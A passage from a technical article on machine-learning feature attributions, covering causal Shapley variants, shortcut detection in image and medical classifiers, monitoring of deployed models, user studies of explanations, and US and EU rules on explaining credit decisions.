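| Income → collateral, collateral → score, income → score | 0 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| Income → score, income → collateral, collateral → score | 2/8 | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| Average | 1/12 | 1/3 | 5/24 |

Income gets 1/12 + 1/3 = 5/12, and collateral gets 5/24. The other methods divide the same 5/8 differently:

| Method | Income | Collateral |
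|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| Edge interventions | 0.417 | 0.208 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.438 | 0.188 |

All three causal methods give income more credit than collateral, because income also makes collateral more likely. Asymmetric values give income the least credit of the three because they always reveal income before collateral, so income never gets credit for completing the pair. Edge interventions give income that credit in one of the three orders. However, an arrow of zero strength still changes their results. In the earlier example, it changes the two contributions of 1/4 to 1/6 and 1/3.

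### Tests against known effects

In a simulation, researchers can calculate the true effect of setting a feature and compare it with the contributions. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for a version of Integrated Gradients that follows a causal graph. As a feature moves from its reference value to its actual value, the features it affects move too, and the method credits that movement to the cause. For the December day, it assigns −1,000 to season and +800 to temperature. This violates the dummy axiom, because season receives a contribution even though the model does not use it.

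One evaluation of a new method ranked features by their true effects on a trained model's output. For features with no causes in the graph, the new method matched this ranking almost perfectly and causal Shapley values came close. Ordinary Integrated Gradients and conditional Shapley values did considerably worse. However, the two leading methods had access to the exact equations relating the features, which real users rarely have.

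A second test used simulated cells with a known network of genes. The new method was the best at identifying the transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) that drove the simulation. It performed worse when Michiels and colleagues removed or reversed arrows in the graph, but adding false arrows made almost no difference. A hidden common cause distorted the sizes of the contributions, and a better model of the known relationships could not fix this.

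Other tests are less informative because they define the correct answer much as the method itself does. Wang and colleagues report that Shapley Flow made no errors on direct and indirect effects in linear models, while marginal contributions were exact for direct effects but missed indirect ones. Shapley Flow gives the true effects by definition when the model is linear and the graph is assumed to be correct, so this test mainly checks that the program works. Sun and colleagues report an average error of 0.12 for edge interventions on census data, against 0.21 for causal Shapley values. They calculated the "correct" contributions by applying asymmetric causal values to a graph with some features split into copies.

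Physical systems with known equations provide a more independent standard. Higgs and colleagues studied the Lorenz-63 system, an especially favourable case because its three inputs completely determine what happens next, so there can be no hidden common cause. The signs of a forecasting network's contributions mostly agreed with those derived from the equations, provided that both came from the same family of explanation. Among good forecasts, the contributions that differed most from those derived from the equations came from calm regions, where small errors grow slowly and a wrong response to the inputs has little effect on the forecast. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that contributions reflect real causes, even when every cause is an input.

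Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that their contributions reflect causal effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the contributions assigned to features inside a neural network with the measured effects of altering those features. In one part of the study, SHAP and two other methods had correlations with one another of 0.42 to 0.80, but all three matched the measured effects poorly.

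### From contributions to experiments

The best argument for using contributions in causal research is that they can suggest which experiments to run. Lipton notes that a simple regression might reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between thalidomide and birth defects. A biologist studying thousands of genes cannot test them all, so a ranking that puts the causal genes even somewhat nearer the top saves work. Michiels and colleagues intend their rankings for this purpose and say that experiments should confirm any gene prioritised this way.

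The most useful ranking depends on what the biologist is looking for. In real immune cells exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein, the causal method was better at ranking the transcription factors thought to control the response. Ordinary Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP gave higher ranks to genes whose activity had changed, which may be good markers of exposure without controlling the response. The evidence about which genes control the response is less certain than in the simulations, because it came from databases and an inferred network.

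Contributions can also suggest bad hypotheses. Wang and colleagues explained predictions of survival based on a health survey, and for one person the conditional contribution of age was −0.26, although older people in the data tended to die sooner. This person's magnesium level was typical of someone older, so learning their actual age lowered the expected risk. A doctor who read the number as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that age is protective. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Causal SHAP* that such mistakes could lead to misguided treatment.

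A causal graph helps only if its arrows are right, and the data may not be enough to determine them. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea alone, although obesity is also recorded. If a genetic predisposition causes both conditions, obesity's causal Shapley value is 0. If each condition worsens the other, obesity gets half of the credit for its indirect effect. Both causal structures can produce exactly the same data on obesity and apnoea, so collecting more of the same data would not show which one is right.

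Ng and colleagues estimate the graph from data instead of asking an expert. Their procedure starts with every pair of variables linked, removes links between those that appear independent once others are known, and then determines the direction of as many remaining links as possible. Several graphs may remain possible, so it averages the estimated effects over them. It then weights each feature's contribution using that feature's estimated effect on the outcome.

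This would not solve the pension problem. If the data omit job security, pensions and repayment remain associated, and the procedure would keep that link. The weighting would also give 0 to a feature with no path to the outcome, even if the classifier uses it, so an auditor could miss that a lender's scores depend on an irrelevant feature.

When the graph is uncertain, researchers should compute the contributions under each plausible version and prioritize features that rank highly in all of them. An experiment can then test those features. To test the effect of a pension, employers could enrol a random half of the workers without one and leave everyone's job security unchanged. In the example, the enrolled workers would score 32 points higher than the others but repay at the same rate.

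## Transferability: will the model hold up outside its training data?

A classifier that relies on an association, such as the one between pensions and repayment, predicts well as long as the association lasts. Lipton uses "transferability" for a model's ability to keep working when conditions change. Developers usually train a model on a random part of their data and test it on the rest. Both parts come from the same time and place, so a good test result shows only that the model works on more cases of the same kind.

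Conditions can change unintentionally, as when shoppers' tastes shift. Decisions based on a model can also alter the outcomes it predicts, and people can adapt their behaviour to it. In Lipton's example, borrowers can improve the debt ratio used in their credit score by requesting a higher credit limit and spending as much as before, without becoming more able to repay.

### Asthma and pneumonia

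*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A hospital that followed the model might have sent them home, and without that treatment their risk would have been much higher. A random test split could not reveal this problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same care.

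The pattern was discovered because one of the models was a set of rules that people could read, not through a post-hoc explanation. The project team assumed that the neural networks, which were the most accurate models, had learned the asthma pattern too. The team rejected them because nobody could tell what else they had learned, and chose logistic regression instead. That model also treated asthma as protective, but the team could simply change the weight for asthma.

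Caruana and colleagues later trained a transparent model on 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and it was slightly more accurate than a random forest. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with two similar patterns that the original project had missed, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. According to a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too.

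Feature contributions could have exposed the asthma pattern in the neural network, since asthma would probably have contributed negatively for patients who had it. But someone with medical knowledge would have had to look at the contributions for such a patient and question why asthma's was negative.

### LIME's experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested in 2016 whether people notice such problems when they see LIME's explanations. In one experiment, two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first had learned from the original posts, in which headers and authors' names often gave away the answer. The second had learned from a version without many of these clues. Ribeiro and colleagues also collected 819 web pages on each subject to see how the classifiers would do elsewhere:

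| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier that did better on the held-out posts was the wrong one to choose. People recruited online who were not machine learning experts compared explanations of the two classifiers for six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. Participants were good at picking the better classifier, and did best with LIME and with documents selected to cover the most influential words. In a follow-up, participants improved the worse classifier by marking words for removal, which took just under 11 minutes over three rounds.

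The other experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. Its 20 training photographs showed every wolf in snow and no husky in snow, and it learned to answer "wolf" whenever it saw snow. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, including two mistakes, a husky in snow and a wolf without it. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations:

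| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. Both experiments are a decade old and used simple classifiers with known flaws. They are good evidence that people can recognise a shortcut (a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no lasting connection with it) once an explanation points to it. But the researchers had made the shortcuts easier to find. The online participants knew that they were choosing between a better and a worse classifier, and the students saw the two photographs that revealed the classifier's reliance on snow. Developers checking their own model often have neither advantage.

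### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder situation. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. To create a shortcut, they added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the tag, pattern or blur to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

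They then explained images that contained the tag, and measured how closely each explanation resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. A value of 1 means that the two are identical:

| Images | Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
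| Dogs | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when a classifier relied on it. On the dog photographs, however, they highlighted it about as strongly when the classifier did not rely on it, so a developer could easily raise a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed a classifier's reliance on a blurred background.

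No explanation can highlight the tag if the images chosen for inspection do not contain it. Explanations of such images differed, often considerably, between flawed and normal classifiers, but a developer usually has no normal classifier for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. The median rating of the flawed classifier was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad explanations, whether or not they had been warned about possible shortcuts. The contributions therefore made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The only group with a median of 2 had been warned and saw a different type of explanation, which measures how much a classifier depends on a concept the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*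 (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc methods may detect unsuspected shortcuts.

Newer work strengthens the concern about false alarms. In 2019, researchers used an attribution method to show that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with controls in *Feature salience*. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. Classifiers from the first condition clearly used the watermark. Their AUC, the probability that a random dog scores higher than a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

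All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whatever the classifier had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or merely common during training explained only 2% to 3%.

The measure ignored the signs of the contributions, and those signs might have separated the classifiers better. The reference may also account for part of the effect. When Clark and colleagues reversed the numerical coding of brightness, the watermark lost importance under several methods, including Integrated Gradients. This would be expected if the software's default reference is an image of zeros, which is black under one coding and white under the other.

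### Shortcuts in medical images

Research on COVID-19 provides the strongest case for using contributions to find shortcuts. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt chest X-ray classifiers of a kind that many teams had recently published. The X-rays of infected patients came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and those of other patients came from a single American hospital, so the classifiers could use any difference between the two sources to predict COVID-19. They did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

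Saliency maps, which show contributions on an image, often highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. This suggested that the model was using the letters to make its predictions. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected patients. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the model relied on the markers.

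Testing at another hospital would not have been enough by itself, because the classifiers also used the patient's position in the image, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish data too. A shortcut that works at both hospitals doesn't reduce performance until the classifier is used at a third hospital where the shortcut fails.

Without a follow-up test, maps like these are hard to interpret. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports maps that highlight heart-monitor wires and annotations, which may be shortcuts or, given Clark and colleagues' results, just conspicuous objects. Other shortcuts have no location to highlight. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that the contrast and sharpness of a whole X-ray can serve as shortcuts.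 *Mask of Truth*, which covers eye photographs as well as X-rays, warns that a classifier may use the correct region but the wrong feature within it.

More direct tests are becoming available. *RoentMod* adds a realistic synthetic disease to a normal chest X-ray and measures how much a classifier's predictions change for that disease and for others. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) tests classifiers on cases where a suspected cue is present but the correct label is the opposite of what the cue suggests. If a classifier treats a director's name as a sign of a positive review, it should mislabel negative reviews containing the name as positive more often than negative reviews in a control group without it.

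Explanations may also help to repair a classifier. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared ways to correct image classifiers when very few training images contradict the shortcut. Methods based on explanations generally worked better than the others. The most consistent one adds altered images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. But most of the methods require knowing which images contain the shortcut, and an automatic tool that groups images by their contribution maps worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions rare. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) instead trace a prediction to regions of particular training images, and report finding shortcuts that ordinary contributions did not reveal.

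### From one instance to another population

One explanation is weak evidence of how well a model will work on a new population, partly because it covers so few cases. If a shortcut affects 5% of predictions, six randomly chosen explanations have a 74% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 to reduce that chance below 5%. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a single explanation is not enough to judge a model, so they select a varied set of instances to explain.

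The more basic problem is that a wrong prediction can have the same contributions as a correct one, as with the loan applicant who had lost their job. If hospitals stopped giving asthma patients intensive care, many more of these patients would die, but the pneumonia model would still return the same scores and contributions for them.

Contributions can also change when the model does not. Suppose a pneumonia model subtracts 0.5 from a patient's log-odds of death for asthma, regardless of the other features. The marginal contribution of the asthma entry is then −0.5 × (1 − share of patients with asthma) for a patient with asthma, and +0.5 × that share for a patient without it:

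| | General hospital | Lung clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 10% | 80% |
| Contribution for a patient with asthma | −0.45 | −0.10 |
| Contribution for a patient without asthma | +0.05 | +0.40 |

The model is the same at both places, so the gap between patients with and without asthma is 0.5 at both. A doctor at the clinic might wrongly conclude from the small contribution of −0.10 that asthma hardly matters to the model there.

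Someone who monitors a model over time should therefore keep the reference fixed. If the clinic uses its own patients as the reference, asthma's average contribution is 0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0, which hides the difference between the two populations. With the general hospital's patients as the reference, the average is 0.8 × (−0.45) + 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.35, which is how much the clinic's larger share of asthma patients changes its average log-odds.

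### Monitoring a model after deployment

Lenders and hospitals often wait months or years to learn the true outcomes, so a warning that does not depend on them would be useful. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the distribution of feature contributions on new cases with that on earlier ones. In its experiments, this comparison detected changes in the inputs better than the best existing methods. A change in a feature that the model ignores would not affect marginal contributions, so the method focuses on changes that affect the model's output. However, it cannot predict how much accuracy will fall, because the link between features and outcomes may also have changed.

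Shapley values can also divide up a change in a model's average prediction. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *ShapShift*, treat changes in the make-up of the population as the items that share the credit, in place of features. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants used to have a stable income, and 60% of those had collateral or a guarantor, so the loan classifier approved 30% of all applicants. Now 80% have a stable income, and 50% of those have collateral or a guarantor, so it approves 40%. The rise of 10 points divides as follows:

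| Change | If it comes first | If it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More applicants with a stable income | +18 | +15 | +16.5 |
| Fewer of them with collateral or a guarantor | −5 | −8 | −6.5 |

For a single decision tree, this accounts for the whole change. For other models, the method approximates the model with one tree and reports the rest of the change as unexplained. Across 250 comparisons between American states and years in census data, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for each type of model. A bank could use the result to learn why its approval rate has risen, but not whether the additional loans are good.

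Explaining a loss of accuracy requires at least some true outcomes from the new population. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) studied cases where the relationship between features and outcome has changed. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model's score and learns a correction to it that uses as few features as possible. These features are the likely sources of the loss of accuracy.

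They compared a version of SGShift with a simpler use of SHAP. The simpler method trains one model on the old data and another on the new, then ranks features by how much their Shapley values differ. In simulations based on three sets of medical records, they changed the effects of a few features and tested how well each method identified them. The AUC was 0.76 to 0.82 with SHAP and 0.86 to 0.99 with SGShift. The simulated changes suited a method that looks for small corrections, but SGShift also did better when more than 60% of the features had changed. On real COVID-19 records, SGShift showed that respiratory failure had become a weaker predictor of hospitalisation after Omicron appeared, which fits other evidence that Omicron affected the lungs less severely.

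SGShift needs few outcomes by machine-learning standards. With 100 cases from the new population, it found more than half of the changed features in one simulation. Waiting for those outcomes may be acceptable for a film recommender, but if hospitals had used the pneumonia model to decide whom to admit, SGShift could have identified asthma as the source of the errors only after enough asthma patients had gone home without intensive care.

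## Informativeness: what a person learns from contributions

Contributions may teach a person something useful even if they cannot show whether a model will work in other settings. Lipton calls this purpose informativeness and illustrates it with a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. An explanation can be informative without revealing how the model works. For example, a diagnosis program could help a doctor by pointing to similar cases.

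People can feel informed without having learned anything, so researchers need a test that does not rely on people's opinions of what they learned. One option is to ask people to predict the model's output. Someone who has learned from the feature contributions for a few loan applicants should predict the model's decisions better than someone who has not seen those contributions. The predictions can be for other applicants or for the same applicants with some entries changed.

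### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output for a given case, and in counterfactual simulation, for an altered version of a case. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and people in census data as earning more or less than $50,000.

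In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They studied the same 16 cases again with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, students saw a case and the model's prediction, and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that students could not succeed by giving the true label.

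Before seeing explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. The table shows the change in percentage points afterwards, with 95% margins of error:

| Method | What it shows | Reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Contributions of five features | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | A rule that makes the prediction very likely | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
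| Prototype | A similar example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision Boundary | Edits that lead to a different prediction | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on census records produced a clear improvement. This result is encouraging for contributions, but the evidence is weak. If no method had any effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would still show a result as strong as LIME's about 13% of the time. No participants repeated the test without explanations, so seeing the cases a second time could also have contributed to the improvement, although the small changes for other methods suggest that practice made little difference. Similar examples, the kind of explanation Lipton had in mind, improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points but did not improve forward predictions.

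LIME can fail to show how an edit will affect a prediction. In one film review, changing three words, including "human" to "devoid", switched the prediction from positive to negative. LIME had given all three words contributions smaller than 0.04, so a reader would not have expected the switch. LIME estimates the effect of deleting a word, but replacing it with another may have a much larger effect.

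Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME and the composite explanations received the highest ratings, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's output more accurately with explanations they rated higher.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the data. Forward predictions based on weighing features were right 49% to 56% of the time on mushroom data and 74% to 76% of the time on wine quality data.

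Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) instructs a language model to act as a person with limited knowledge of statistics. The language model receives the contributions, sometimes with a written explanation of them, and must predict whether a change to the input will raise the output by more than 5%, lower it by more than 5%, or do neither. It is also instructed to consider how the changed feature's contribution might change, which a list of contributions does not show.

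*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as judges, which is better than using language models alone if the aim is to learn what people understand. A language model can process a long table without tiring, so its success shows that the table contains the information but not that a loan officer would find it.

### Misreading the plots

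Data scientists also misread contributions. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 of them look for problems in a data set and a model. Five used SHAP plots, and six used plots of a transparent model that adds up one curve per feature. All had a printed tutorial.

The researchers had planted several problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One, who was using the transparent model, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that the data listed federal employees under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

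Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw these plots were less confident in the model, so they paid some attention to the content. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable. Across both groups, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

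Participants read the transparent model's plots more accurately than SHAP's. The two tools explained different models and drew different plots, so the study cannot show whether Shapley contributions are inherently harder to understand. It does show that a short tutorial is not enough to teach people to understand them.

### What a list of contributions leaves out

A reader who understands every number may still be unable to predict what a change would do, because the list leaves out how features work together. Suppose two lenders reject an applicant who has a stable income but no collateral or guarantor. The first uses the rule from the loan example, and the second requires all three. If the reference is an approved applicant with all three, the Shapley contributions at both lenders are 0 for income, −1/2 for collateral and −1/2 for the guarantor. At the first lender, finding a guarantor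 would be enough to get the loan. At the second, the applicant would need collateral too. (An interaction index would distinguish the two lenders.)

Contributions can be a poor guide to action even when features do not interact. Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 60. An applicant scores 56:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for all applicants | Contribution | How to gain 4 points |
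|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy record | 0 | 18 | −18 | Not possible |
| Income | 20 | 30 | −10 | Earn $8,000 more a year |
| Card balances | 12 | 17 | −5 | Pay off $800 |
| Years at address | 24 | 15 | +9 | Not possible (already at the maximum) |
| Total | 56 | 80 | −24 | |

Since the score is a sum, each feature's marginal contribution is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average. The bankruptcy has by far the largest contribution, but the applicant cannot undo it. Card balances have the smallest of the three negative contributions, but lowering them is the easiest way to get approved.

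The contributions could not have shown this. They measure the distance to the average applicant, who has 80 points, whereas the applicant needs only 60. They also don't show how hard it is to gain a point, or whether the applicant can gain one at all. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for more complicated models, contributions may not even show in which direction to change a feature.

The applicant gets a direct answer from a counterfactual explanation: the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $800 less on credit cards. Usually several changes would have worked, and someone has to choose among them. The applicant could instead pay off $400 and earn $4,000 more a year. The advice is reliable only if the lender keeps the same scorecard and the applicant's other entries stay the same.

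A counterfactual explanation also leaves out the bankruptcy, which could matter even though the applicant cannot change it. If the bankruptcy belongs to someone else with the same name, correcting the record would add at least 18 points. An applicant who heard only about the card balances might never discover the mistake. The best explanation for this applicant would include the main contributions and a change that would lead to approval.

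### Reasons owed to rejected applicants in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that refuse a consumer credit to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the consumer how to obtain them. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

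Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is sufficient. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to be helpful.

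The CFPB accepts two ways of selecting reasons from a scorecard, as well as any method that gives substantially similar results. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. For a scorecard that adds up points, both are contributions with different references. Suppose applicants who barely passed average 12 points for bankruptcy record, 18 for income, 15 for card balances and 16 for years at address:

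| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who barely passed |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy record | −18 | −12 |
| Income | −10 | +2 |
| Card balances | −5 | −3 |
| Years at address | +9 | +8 |

Income is the second most important reason in one column and counts in the applicant's favour in the other. A lender could lawfully use either comparison. The second is probably more useful to this applicant because it draws attention to card balances.

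For a simple scorecard, contributions can therefore meet the American requirement. The lender has to be more careful with a model that has interactions. Conditional contributions can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, and reporting that feature as a reason would violate the rule about factors actually scored. If a lender splits card use into ten inputs, it might also be that none of them ranks among the top four, even if together they were the main reason for the refusal.

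In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. It said that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of these explanations, which might be impossible for some models. The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). The withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons for adverse actions. Regulation B changed in July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns adverse action notices.

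### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European law puts more emphasis on enabling people to challenge a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information, including a score, that suggested her credit was very good.

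The Court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in such cases a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

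For credit profiles like this one, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is closer to a counterfactual than to a list of contributions. In the scorecard example, the statement about paying off $800 would fit the Court's suggestion, but a contribution of −5 for card balances would not. Contributions could still help show which data counted and how much, as long as they describe the model the company actually used. The Court did not endorse or reject any particular method.

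Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the organisation using the system must provide the explanation. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions in which a human took part, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*.

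Contributions alone would not satisfy Article 86 when a loan officer makes the final decision. They explain the model's score, but the applicant is also entitled to know how the officer used that score. If the officer approves some applicants with scores below 60, for instance, the explanation should include why the officer rejected this one.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. Under *Article 113*, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act applies from 2 August 2026 with certain exceptions. Article 86 is not among them, so it appears to apply already. But the rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk are among the exceptions. For uses such as access to essential services, which include credit scoring, those rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A lender could therefore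 argue that Article 86 does not yet cover its credit model.

### Length, format and audience

The CFPB's advice to give no more than four reasons fits the limited evidence on length. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Lage and others in which longer explanations overloaded people. Combining four kinds of explanation did not clearly help the students in Hase and Bansal's study. But a short list can leave out the most useful item. If the lender in the example gave only the two largest negative contributions, measured against all applicants, it would leave out the card balances.

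Plots also cause problems. One data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study asked whether they needed calipers to measure the bars in a SHAP plot. Many others misjudged how much features contributed because they did not notice that different plots used different scales. Another did not fully understand SHAP values or why they were in log-odds, but assumed that the tool's designers had a good reason. Printing each contribution as a number, in the same units as the score, would avoid some of these mistakes.

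Language models can turn contributions into sentences, which may be easier to read. *Quality Without Usefulness* describes such texts in its subtitle as "trust heuristics rather than decision aids", meaning that they may give people a reason to trust a prediction without helping them make a better decision. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) examines whether contributions put into words help to predict a model's response to altered inputs, which is a more useful standard than fluency.

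A written explanation can also add reasons that the contributions do not support, as people do. For example, a data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' survey accepted that widowed people were likely to earn more because they might inherit assets, although the model had no information about inheritance. A fixed template with verified numbers is safer than freely generated text for a letter to rejected applicants.

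Different readers also need different amounts of detail. A data scientist checking the scorecard needs the reference, the value function, the margins of error and the contributions for many applicants. A rejected applicant needs something much shorter, such as:

> Your score was 56, and approval requires 60. The main reasons were a past bankruptcy, your income and your card balances. Please tell us if any of this information is wrong. If your card balances had been $800 lower and everything else the same, we would have approved your application.

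The lender can test this letter before sending it. It could give one group of people the letter and another group only the list of contributions, then ask both whether the applicant would get the loan after paying off $800, and whether the applicant would get it after a raise of $4,000 a year. The correct answer is yes for the payment and no for the raise, which would bring the score to only 58. The letter does not mention the raise, so the second question would show whether its readers had learned anything beyond the one change it describes.
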